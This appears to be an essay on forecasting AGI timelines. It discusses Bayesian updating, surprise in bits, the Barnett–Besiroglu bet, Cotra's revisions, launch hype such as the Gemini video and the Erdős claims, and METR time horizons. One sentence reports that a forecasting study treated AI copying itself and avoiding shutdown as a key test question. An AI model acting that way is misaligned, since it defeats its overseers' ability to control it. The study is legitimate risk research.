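Carlsmith had made the mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of the relevant kind of advanced AI existing by then at 65%. These figures meant that if he ever faced such AI, he would be about 92% confident that things would turn out well. He realised he would be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

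Carlsmith blames this on the difference between accepting something in the abstract and finding it real. People know that they will die, but may take it in only when a doctor shows them the scans. Similarly, he had expected language models to improve quickly, but was still shaken when he first used one of the new models of 2023. The model was consistent with his explicit forecast, which he had not yet absorbed at a gut level.

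A forecaster can look for this problem before a system appears. Suppose she gives AGI within ten years a 10% chance. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that, within two years, a robot will learn unfamiliar household jobs from a spoken explanation, and that seeing one would raise her forecast to 30%. Even if her forecast fell to zero without the robot, her average forecast after two years would be 0.8 × 30% = 24%. That is higher than 10%, so her three numbers can't all be right. She should imagine the robot in detail and then decide which of them to change.

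Carlsmith would usually trust the later reaction, because his future self will have seen more. He makes an exception for known biases. For example, a nervous flyer who expects to panic on the plane shouldn't conclude today that the plane is likely to crash. The later reaction may also be calmer than expected, since a feat that sounded momentous can seem ordinary once a machine has done it. Carlsmith thinks people should take calmer reactions seriously too, not only the ones that increase their worry.

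Some predictable rises in a forecast are legitimate. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of ending in a waterfall. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. Most likely there will be no sign, and the chance of dying will then rise to 10%. The passengers can foresee this rise, but it is small. If a passenger sees no sign and raises his estimate to 50%, either he has learned something else or he didn't believe his earlier figures.

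Carlsmith also thinks that people should usually expect new evidence to favour what they already believe. A sceptic about AGI should therefore expect to become more sceptical as the years pass, for example because progress stalls. If each new system makes her less sceptical, she has reason to suspect that her original forecast was too low. But jumping to certainty would be the same kind of error in the other direction.

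A forecaster also shouldn't hold back from changing her forecast just to stay consistent. If she once said 1% and, after thinking it through properly, now believes 20%, her old forecast implied at most a 5% chance that she would ever reach 20%. In such a case, Carlsmith advises admitting the mistake and giving the new number.

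## How can surprise be measured, and what should it change?

Forecasters often say they changed a timeline because a new system surprised them. The size of a surprise depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave the outcome beforehand:

surprise = −log₂(probability)

Surprise can be measured in bits. If a forecaster gave an outcome a 50% chance and it happens, it carries 1 bit of surprise, as much as a fair coin landing heads. A 25% chance corresponds to 2 bits, 4% to about 4.6 and 1% to about 6.6.

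### Why surprise alone doesn't favour early dates

The strength of evidence depends on how much more surprising an outcome is under one hypothesis than under another. In the bookcase-robot example, the system had a 60% chance under S (scaling is enough) and a 30% chance under N (AGI needs new ideas), so the surprise is 0.74 bits under S and 1.74 bits under N. The difference is 1 bit, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 2.

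If the chances had been 6% and 3%, the forecaster's surprise would have been 4.7 bits instead of 1.4. But the difference between the hypotheses would still be 1 bit, so her forecast would move by the same amount.

An outcome with a 1% chance under both S and N is very surprising but favours neither. It may mean that she has left out a hypothesis. If she had given "something else" a 5% probability, and the outcome had a 20% chance under it, "something else" would now be 51% likely. This shift towards an explanation she can't describe gives her no reason to prefer early dates to late ones.

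Some outcomes are improbable only because the forecaster described them in detail. If she spreads her forecast evenly over 100 possible test scores, any score will carry 6.6 bits of surprise. She should therefore compare her surprise with the amount she expected, which is the average over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the 100 scores, that average is also 6.6 bits, so no score would surprise her more than she expected. For a yes-or-no question with a 4% chance of "yes", the average is only 0.24 bits, while a "yes" carries 4.6 bits, about 19 times as much. One such result may be bad luck, but several in a year suggest a fault in her view of AI.

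### The bet against short timelines

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both study AI progress, responded to the short-timelines alarm of April 2022 with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that no more than one of seven milestones would be reached by the start of 2026, or to bet on the same outcome by the start of 2030 at odds of 3 to 1 in their favour. Anyone who took the 2030 bet risked three dollars to win one, so it was worth taking only for someone who thought there was more than a 75% chance that at least two milestones would be reached by then.

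Several readers thought the odds did not fit the view being challenged. The alarm's author had given dangerous AI a chance of just over 30%, and someone could believe that without being 75% sure of two milestones. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should find them much more likely than AGI itself. Otherwise AGI would have to arrive "pretty much out of nowhere". Others answered that an AI could become dangerous through software alone, without being able to do physical tasks such as washing dishes. Some also complained that money is worth little to a winner who expects a catastrophe. One known solution is for the sceptic to pay at the start and be repaid with winnings if the world survives.

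Two people took the bet. Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December 2023, both more than two years before the first deadline. Around the time he conceded, Barnett went through the milestones again and was shocked by how poor his reasoning had been.

| Milestone | Barnett's view in hindsight |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects | Guessing earns 25%, and scores were already on course to pass 90% within a few years |
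| A training run of more than 10³⁰ operations, or on $1 billion of hardware at cloud prices | The existing trend would reach this in time |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in APPS, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass its checks |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than he had believed |
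| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away reliably, at close to human speed | Still looked hard |
| Tesla cars that make less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

The bet was also bolder than it looked, because two milestones out of seven were enough to lose it. If the milestones had been independent, even odds would have been fair only if each had about a 23% chance. At 25% each, Barnett and Besiroglu would already have been more likely to lose than to win. (In fact, several milestones depended on the same advances. That makes it likelier that they all fail together, so the true threshold was probably somewhat higher.)

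Losing an even bet isn't very surprising in itself. Barnett said he had never been very confident of winning, only confident enough to think the bet worthwhile. If he gave himself a 60% chance, losing amounted to 1.3 bits of surprise. Losing so early was more surprising, but nobody can calculate how much more because he hadn't published a forecast of when each milestone would be reached.

### Was the test easy or the AI good?

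Barnett's confidence first dropped in the summer of 2022, when a Google language model did far better on MATH than any earlier system. He cut his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, the probabilities at which each bet broke even. But he brought his median date for AGI forward by only a few years.

His explanation was that MATH had turned out to be easy. He had relied on other people's descriptions of it as difficult. When he downloaded the problems, he found that many only required putting numbers into a formula, and ordinary mathematical software could solve some of them. The earlier record, 6.9%, was also a poor guide to what AI could do, because it came from a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and nobody had trained a larger model for the test.

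One of Barnett's critics accepted most of this but thought he should still have shortened his timeline substantially. The critic argued that if better prompts and cleaner data were enough to produce such a jump, the models of April 2022 already had much of the ability, and Barnett had underestimated them. The critic offered a second bet at the same odds, with a new milestone in place of MATH. Barnett declined, saying he had been careless the first time and didn't know of a good replacement.

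As a rough illustration, suppose an onlooker gives the alarm's claim a 10% chance of being true. She thinks two milestones would almost certainly be reached by 2026 if the claim is true (95%), but probably not if it is false (40%). If both are reached, the claim's probability rises to 21%. If she then decides the milestones were so easy that they had an 80% chance of being reached even if the claim were false, the probability is only 12%. So Barnett was right that passing an easy test is weak evidence. His critic was also right, because an error about what today's AI can do makes every later date in the forecast wrong too.

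"The test was easy" is a convenient excuse for a forecaster who has just lost a bet. Barnett's claim deserves some credit because he had read the problems. But they were public when he made the bet, and if he had read them then, he would not have offered such poor odds.

### Barnett's revision

By December 2022, Barnett had moved much further. Barnett's *Updating my AI timelines* (2022) gives a median of 2047 and a most likely year of around 2035. His milestone was the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30%, or an event of similar importance, and he thought that AI could be general and dangerous well before then. He gave these reasons:

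- Language models could reason through long chains of steps better than he had thought possible.
- He had built a forecasting model with a median of 2037, and trusted it more than his intuition, which favoured much later dates.
- AI might speed up AI research.
- He had underestimated the benefits of scaling and the chance that companies would soon spend $10–100 billion on training.
- Almost everyone else with long timelines was shortening them, which he thought meant something even after allowing for a bandwagon effect.
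- He now expected regulation to delay AI by three to ten years, not 20.

Only Barnett's first reason was mainly about seeing what an AI system could do, and even there he didn't credit the system with major new abilities. He had experimented with earlier versions of GPT-3 and got superficial, often incoherent conversation. ChatGPT showed him that he had been bad at writing prompts. He wrote that the change reflected "my own prior state of ignorance". Someone who had already got good results from the older models had much less reason to change their forecast.

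A new ability can be hard to tell from one that people had overlooked. Another reader reported that an older model gave nonsense half the time on puzzles about cause and effect, such as whether a window would still break if only one of two people threw a rock at it. ChatGPT handled these easily, which seemed to be a real advance. But when someone else tried the rock puzzle on the same older model, it got the answer right.

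After Barnett conceded the bet, a reader told him that he should now believe the alarm's forecast of dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett disagreed, because the date depended on which milestone he was forecasting. Over two years, his median forecast for AI that does very well on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He still expected regulation, war or other setbacks to leave a long gap between the two milestones.

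### Cotra's revision

Between 2020 and 2022, Ajeya Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. The probability she gave for its arrival by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3, or 1.6 bits of evidence.

Little of this came from watching new systems. Her largest change was to decide that AI would be transformative once it could automate most AI research, even if it couldn't yet automate the rest of science. She also corrected her figure for how much computing a dollar bought in 2020, which had been nearly ten times too low. In her model, that error equaled about eight years of falling hardware prices. AI had beaten forecasters' expectations on some tests, and she counted this as a reason for earlier dates but wasn't sure how much weight to give it. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale, but she had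 already given an 80% chance that 2020's methods would be enough, so she learned little from two more years of success.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten found this suspicious, because Cotra had said that her changes came mostly from thinking and talking, "rather than updates from events in the world", yet they matched the changing mood of the people around her. Cotra had raised the problem herself, noting that most of her friends expected AGI soon and that she constantly heard criticism that her dates were too late, but hardly any that they were too early. However, she was also tempted to change her dates too little, because a large change would make her earlier report look worse.

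Cotra's revised dates still look late. According to Astral Codex Ten, the main fault in her 2020 model was its low estimate of algorithmic progress. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered this to 30%, which proved far too low, because she thought progress would be slower on harder and less well-defined tasks. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where more of the easy gains are left.

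Small errors in a growth rate become large over time. Cotra's figures implied that effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year. Over five years, the first rate multiplies it by about 600 and the second by about 140,000. Progress that would take 20 years at the first rate takes about 11 at the second.

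Critics had focused much more on the model's strangest feature, its comparisons with brains and evolution. One of these estimated the computing done by every animal brain in history. But Astral Codex Ten found that removing all the comparisons except the most plausible one barely changes the result. The model's forecast was also too narrow, because it used single values for key inputs where it should have used ranges. It gave AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as the middle of today's forecasts. If AGI does arrive by then, the surprise under her model will be at least 3.3 bits.

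### Expect AGI sooner, or trust the model less?

Forecasters who have repeatedly underestimated AI progress draw one of two lessons. Some move their dates earlier because they think AI will probably beat their next forecast too. Others conclude that their model is unreliable and widen their range of dates. The two changes have almost the same effect on the probability that AGI arrives soon, but very different effects on the probability that it arrives in the distant future.

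| Forecast | Median wait for AGI | Less than 10 years | More than 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 years | 4% | 4% |
| Wider range | 20 years | 19% | 19% |
| Earlier dates | 14 years | 20% | 0.4% |

(These figures assume a log-normal distribution, in which a wait half as long as the median is as likely as one twice as long.)

A forecaster should move her dates earlier when she can identify the error and expects it to continue. Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress is a clear example, because correcting the rate moves every date in the model earlier. If the forecaster only misjudged what present systems can do, as Barnett did before ChatGPT, she should make a single correction and keep her estimate of the pace of progress.

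A wider range makes more sense when results miss on both sides, or when nobody knows why they missed. For example, when Cotra scored her 2025 predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about AI's test scores and much too pessimistic about companies' revenue. Moving all her dates in one direction wouldn't have fixed both errors. For someone who already expects AGI within two years, a wider range mostly means adding later dates, because there is hardly any room for earlier ones.

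Five unrelated results that all beat a forecaster's median carry 5 bits of surprise. Results with a common cause, like the four releases that shared a training technique, carry less.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast AI's time horizon on software tasks, at 50% reliability, for the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, a new model reached an estimated 12 hours, though the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. Her January forecast implied only about a 1% chance of that, so if her second forecast is right, the surprise is nearly 7 bits.

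Her forecast of the larger milestone hardly moved. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and other forecasters had told her this seemed a bit high. After the surprise, she again thought 10% was about right, because automating research also takes judgement and creativity, and AI was still worse at these than human researchers. But she no longer saw any reliable trend that ruled out full automation by that date.

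Cotra had also made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026. She gave five easier tasks an 80% chance each and five harder ones 20%. By August, AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem of that year's mathematical Olympiad, but it was still far from being able to organise a wedding. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) estimates that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. She still didn't think she should "mechanically" raise the probabilities she gave to the most extreme milestones, partly because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and AI tends to be better at those.

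Her caution seems justified. Her forecasts implied that AI would manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. If the year ends that way, her total surprise will be 7.2 bits, the amount she should have expected. The surprise was how early some results came, which yes-or-no questions about the end of the year can't measure.

A group and its members may also need to react differently to the same result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much after one overestimate, but some individuals perhaps should. People who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than people who expected it later, so a result close to the group's forecast can still count against one camp.

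### Deciding in advance what a result would mean

A forecaster can avoid many of these arguments by writing down, before a system comes out, how likely each result is and what it would do to her long-range forecast. Suppose a company is about to test a robot on household jobs it has never seen, with only spoken instructions. Using the earlier starting point of 30% for S, she might record this:

| Jobs completed | Chance under S | Chance under N | Surprise | AGI within ten years |
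|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 20% | 50% | 1.3 bits | 12% |
| 20–60% | 50% | 40% | 1.2 bits | 21% |
| Over 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.6 bits | 30% |

The first two results are about equally surprising, but one lowers her forecast from 18.5% to 12% and the other raises it slightly. She can also use the table to check that her forecasts are consistent, because the three possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, average 18.5%. Before filling in the table, she should look at the jobs and find out how well existing robots do on them; Barnett skipped the equivalent steps.

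She also has to choose which results are worth forecasting. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this in *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute report. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and asked which earlier events would most change their estimates. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event and what their extinction forecast would be if it did or didn't happen.

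McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to change a forecast. A simple version is the average size of the change, weighted by how likely each answer is. These three events would all affect the ten-year AGI forecast of 18.5%:

| Event | Chance | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if not | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bookcase robot appears | 39% | 25.8% | 13.9% | 5.7 points |
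| A system appears that both S and N made likely | 83% | 19.6% | 12.9% | 1.9 points |
| A feat that would prove S | 1% | 50% | 18.2% | 0.6 points |

The most dramatic event is the least useful one to watch for, because it will almost certainly not happen.

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Even popular questions about famous milestones weren't very informative. Resolving a long-running bet on the Turing test would remove only 0.27% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction, and resolving a question about AI matching human intelligence would remove only 0.14%. The best question from the interviews, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments failing to respond, would remove 6.3%.

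These scores measure what eight people thought would change their minds, after they spent at most a minute on each question. They also concern extinction, not the date of AGI. Someone can learn that AGI is close without thinking extinction is more likely, so a question that is useless for forecasting extinction may still be very useful for forecasting when AGI will arrive.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The two groups looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would bring their forecasts of catastrophe closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but the groups expected even a top question like this to close only about 5% of the gap. Progress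 in most AI abilities hardly mattered to the disagreement, which is understandable since both groups already gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically valuable thinking by 2100. Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds, but relying on this could easily lead people to copy each other.

Public platforms can collect conditional forecasts too. In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), forecasters estimate the chance of extinction with and without each of four earlier events. For AGI dates, Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing on triggers that would force people with long timelines to reconsider. One of their examples, from April 2026, is AI completing several-week software projects without help. The months-long projects that Redwood Research reported seem to meet this trigger, so anyone who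 accepted it should by now have reconsidered or explained why easily checked projects don't count.

Nobody knows yet how often people follow their own conditional forecasts when the results arrive. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this once their questions begin to resolve in 2030.

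## How much should publicity count?

A forecaster may have written down what each test result would mean, but in the first days after a launch, while she waits for those results, she mostly has the developer's announcement, a video and other people's excitement. Some of this is hype, meaning attention or confidence that goes beyond what the system's test results support. A heavily advertised system isn't necessarily hyped, since its results may justify the advertising. A claim that is hype when it's made can also turn out to be true years later.

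### What an announcement is worth

AI companies announce breakthroughs so often that one more is weak evidence that AGI is near. Suppose a developer has a 0.9 probability of announcing a breakthrough this year if AGI is less than ten years away, and 0.8 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so an announcement would raise a forecaster's probability of AGI within ten years from 18.5% to about 20%. A year without an announcement would be much stronger evidence, with a ratio of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, and would lower her probability from 18.5% to about 10%.

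An announcement is stronger evidence when companies rarely make false ones. In the bookcase-robot example, a working robot had a 60% chance of appearing under S (scaling is enough) and a 30% chance under N (AGI needs new ideas). Assume that a company with a working robot always announces it, and that a company without one sometimes announces one anyway, using a well-edited video.

| Chance of an announcement without a working robot | Likelihood ratio | AGI within ten years |
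|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 26% |
| 10% | 1.73 | 24% |
| 50% | 1.23 | 21% |
| 100% | 1 | 18.5% |

If outside testers later confirm that the robot works, her forecast goes to 26% whichever row she started from. She shouldn't then raise it further for the announcement, because the test already covers anything she could learn from the announcement. If the testers find that the robot doesn't work, her forecast should fall to 14%, below where it was before the announcement, because she now knows that the company has no such robot.

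### Two readings of Gato

In May 2022, people drew opposite conclusions from Gato within a day of each other. The Next Web's *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI* (2022) compared Gato to a games console that stores 600 games and concluded that AGI probably wouldn't arrive in our lifetimes. Nando de Freitas, a senior researcher at DeepMind, replied on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

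De Freitas meant more than size by "scale". His thread, which The Next Web reprinted, also called for models that are safer, more efficient and faster, with better memory, more kinds of data and more innovative data. He thought that solving these problems would deliver AGI and that philosophy about symbols wouldn't help. He gave no date, but The Next Web reported that he believed humanity was on the verge of AGI "within our lifetimes".

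His list is so broad that almost any later advance would fit it. Better memory, for instance, might need an idea that nobody has had yet, which would count as N in the worked example. Gato didn't justify his confidence either, since learning one skill had helped it little with the others.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, answered de Freitas in a newsletter article, *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. He called the view "Scaling-Uber-Alles", though he admitted that this was not entirely fair because de Freitas knew that size alone wouldn't be enough. Marcus pointed out that DALL-E 2 got it wrong when asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube, while an earlier model did better. Flamingo gave confused answers about a picture, and Gato made similar mistakes in the examples that DeepMind had published. Some of his best evidence came from inside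 DeepMind, where Murray Shanahan had shared the Flamingo conversation and written that he saw "very little in Gato" to suggest that scaling alone would produce human-level generalisation.

Readers could check Marcus's examples, which made them better evidence than a slogan. But the mistakes of 2022 models couldn't show whether larger models would keep making them. Marcus argued that success on some problems doesn't guarantee success on the rest. That is a good reason not to be certain of S, but it doesn't make a late date likely.

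The Next Web went much further and suggested that Gato, DALL-E and GPT-3 had put AGI decades or even centuries further away. That follows only if systems like these are more likely to appear when AGI is distant than when it is near. But then, if DeepMind had failed to build Gato, that would have been a reason to expect AGI sooner, which is hard to believe. The article's better argument was that DeepMind had worked on AGI for over a decade and still hadn't built an AI that could learn new things without training. Anyone who had expected such an AI by 2022 had some reason to move their AGI forecast later, but not by centuries.

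### Edited videos, chosen tests and money

Google launched its Gemini models on 6 December 2023 with a video in which Gemini seemed to watch a person's hands and talk about what it saw. It commented on a drawing as the person added each line, and explained a trick with a vanishing coin. Gemini had received no sound or video. Google confirmed to the BBC that its staff had typed the prompts and used still frames from the footage (*Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*).

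Google had published some of the real prompts on the day of the launch in Chen's *How it's Made* (2023), a post on its developer blog. In the post, Gemini describes a photograph of a fist as "a person knocking on a wooden door". It recognises rock, paper, scissors when given pictures of all three hand shapes at once, along with the hint "it's a game".

According to the law firm Kelley Drye, Google did disclose in a caption at the start of the video that it had shortened the sequences, and in a note below the "more" button in the description that it had reduced delays. Fortune (2023) reported that a Google vice-president defended the video as "completely real". The advertising watchdog BBB National Programs (2024) later opened an inquiry into whether the video showed Gemini's performance accurately, and Google removed the video from public listing.

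Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, said that the prompts and outputs were real and that the video illustrated what using Gemini "could look like". This defence is partly right. The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023) says that Gemini could interpret pictures this way, but that GPT-4 had already shown the same ability. The impressive new part, instant spoken conversation about live video, came from the editing. A forecaster who already knew about GPT-4 had almost no reason to change her forecast.

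Google also advertised a record score for Gemini Ultra on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. *Google's Multimodal Challenger* points out that Google used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, while most published scores came from a simpler method with five sample questions. GPT-4 scored higher than Gemini Ultra when both used the simpler method.

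A choice of methods can make a victory nearly worthless as evidence. Imagine two equally good models, each with a 50% chance of leading under any one set-up. If the developer of one tries five set-ups and reports the best, it has a 97% chance of finding at least one lead. If its model really is better, and has a 70% chance of leading each time, the figure is 99.8%. The likelihood ratio is only 1.03, compared with 1.4 for a single set-up fixed in advance. (Real set-ups tend to agree with each other more than these imaginary ones, so the loss would usually be smaller.)

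Companies also have money at stake. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion below earlier projections, according to an October 2026 report listed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). But Cotra's 2025 predictions were much too low on revenue, and Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, put Anthropic's revenue at an annual rate of $47 billion by May.

A commercial motive gives people a reason to make a claim whether or not it is true, so their claim is weaker evidence but may still be correct. Critics can have similar motives, because headlines saying AGI will never be achieved also attract readers.

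### Two announcements about Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, and OpenAI has twice drawn wide attention with claims about them.

In October 2025, a claim about GPT-5's ability in mathematics grew as OpenAI's staff repeated it. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes a fairly modest first post, followed by one from the mathematician Mark Sellke about ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

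The list belonged to Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about Erdős's problems. Fortune (2025) quotes his reply to Weil, "This is a dramatic misrepresentation." On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post. The Decoder notes that what GPT-5 did was still useful, because papers on the same problem are often scattered and use different terms.

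On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture is about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a plane. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs and a square grid about 2*n*. A more carefully scaled grid gives *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n*, where *C* is a constant. The term *C*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

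For infinitely many values of *n*, the model found arrangements with at least *n* to the power 1 + δ pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. With that exponent, doubling the number of points multiplies the number of pairs by about 2.02, regardless of how many points there are.

Anyone could have told the two claims apart on the day they appeared:

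| | October 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published with the claim | Posts on social media | A proof, a companion paper and a summary of the model's reasoning |
| Outside checks beforehand | None mentioned | Nine mathematicians verified the proof |
| Evidence that the problem was unsolved | A label on one website | Decades of papers by specialists |
| Wording | "Found solutions", which could mean finding them in papers | A disproof of a named conjecture |

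Both claims came from OpenAI, so the company's reputation didn't help readers tell them apart. A reader who began ignoring its claims about Erdős problems in October would have missed a real breakthrough seven months later. Bloom was a much better guide. He objected at once in October, listed the unit distance problem among his top ten Erdős problems in April 2026, and co-wrote the companion paper with eight other mathematicians in May.

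A forecaster who accepts the proof still has to decide what it implies about AGI. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that Tim Gowers, another of the nine, first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether it would soon be "all over for mathematicians". He was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample through patience and luck, whereas a proof would have needed deep insight. He still considered the result good enough for one of the top mathematics journals.

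The most important detail for AGI forecasts is probably that OpenAI used a general-purpose model, without training it specially for mathematics or aiming it at this problem. Readers could check the proof but had to rely on OpenAI for this detail. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the company published a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original output.

### Dismissing progress because companies promote it

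Companies promote their real advances at least as eagerly as their failures, so promotion alone is not evidence against a system, even after a few episodes like the Gemini video.

Missing evidence, by contrast, can lower the forecast, though only slightly in this example. Suppose that if the robot worked, the company would publish independent test results 70% of the time. If it didn't work, the company would never publish results but would still announce the robot 50% of the time. An announcement without results then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 38% under S and 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 44% under N. The ratio is 0.86, so the forecaster should lower her ten-year chance of AGI from 18.5% to about 17%.

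Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led self-driving research at Tesla, told Patel in October 2025 that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, "just don't work" as substitutes for an employee. In the interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said he expected the remaining problems to take about a decade to solve. He also said the industry was pretending that the results were amazing when they were "slop", perhaps to raise money.

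Karpathy's reasons came from his own work and were better than distrust of companies. He had just written an 8,000-line program for building a small chatbot, and the agents kept misunderstanding it because it didn't follow the usual conventions. His years at Tesla had also made him "very unimpressed by demos". He had taken a perfect ride in a self-driving car around 2014 and thought the technology was close, but 11 years later he considered it far from finished. In his experience, raising reliability from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as raising it from 99% to 99.9%.

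Within about two months, Karpathy had changed his mind about coding agents. By his own account, he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December (The Decoder, *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*). On 26 December, he compared the new tools to a "powerful alien tool" that came without a manual, in a post that got 16 million views (Weichart, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy on the Evolving Programmer Landscape*). A job at an AI lab doesn't explain the change, because he didn't join Anthropic until the following May (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*).

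Wiblin attributes the change mainly to a new model, Claude Opus 4.5. As far as he could tell, nobody had solved continual learning, one of the obstacles Karpathy had listed. Instead, more data and computing power had made mistakes at each step rare enough that handing over a whole task saved time. A small improvement per step can have this effect. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time completes a 50-step task without error 22% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 61%.

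This also suggests why the comparison with self-driving cars misled Karpathy. A coding agent becomes useful at a much lower level of reliability than a self-driving car, because a programmer can test its code before anyone uses it, while a passenger can't correct a car's mistake after a crash. Karpathy had said that the gap between demonstration and product is widest where failure has serious consequences, but he included important software in that category.

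His October description of the agents may have been accurate, since he still said in February 2026 that they "basically didn't work before December" (post quoted in Willison, 2026). His mistake was expecting the fixes to take so long. His reversal was about programming, but his ten-year estimate had also covered memory and other abilities, so the reversal is stronger evidence about when coding will be automated than about when AGI will arrive.

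Enthusiasm for the new agents can also go too far. Karpathy warned that they made false assumptions and sometimes wrote 1,000 lines of code where 100 would do, and he predicted a good deal of "AI hype productivity theater". An October 2026 study listed in AI Forecast Ledger found that agents led to more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review all the code.

### Checks for the first week

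A forecast that covers decades loses almost nothing if the forecaster waits a week before changing it. In that time she can do most of the following:

- Read the developer's most detailed account, usually a paper or technical post, and look for qualifications that the headline leaves out.
- Find out exactly what the system received, including any hints, and whether the developer cut the recording or picked the best of several attempts.
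- Give the same task to an older system. If it succeeds, the new one has shown little.
- Compare test scores only when the models took the test in the same way.
- Look for outside experts who have examined the result itself, especially any who have rejected similar claims before.
- If the system is public, try it on a job whose correct result she already knows. An unusual job is best, because the system may have seen many examples of a common one.

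Some advances take longer to notice. Programmers needed several weeks of ordinary work to find out how good the agents of late 2025 were, and they could easily have missed it in a one-hour trial. The forecaster should therefore repeat the last check after a month or two, with a longer job.

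## Should forecasts follow single releases or long-run trends?

After a month or two of use, a forecaster may know how good a new system is but not whether AI is improving faster than before. To judge that, she has to compare the system with its predecessors on the same scale. Most forecasters who do this use METR's time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index. A trend on either scale is usually a better guide than the latest release, but in 2026 forecasters had to decide whether the trends had changed.

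### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, collects mostly software tasks and works out how long each one takes a skilled person. It then has a model attempt them all. Models nearly always succeed at tasks that take a person a minute or two and usually fail at the longest ones. METR fits a smooth curve to the results, and the model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a 50% success rate.

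A model with a 50% time horizon of eight hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people eight hours, though it may finish them in minutes. This doesn't mean the model can be trusted with a day's work. Suppose, for simplicity, that its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. It will then succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks, but it will reach 99% only on tasks of about five minutes.

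From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. More recent models have improved faster, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a doubling every four months. Horizons grow about 3.3-fold a year at the slower pace and eightfold at the faster one.

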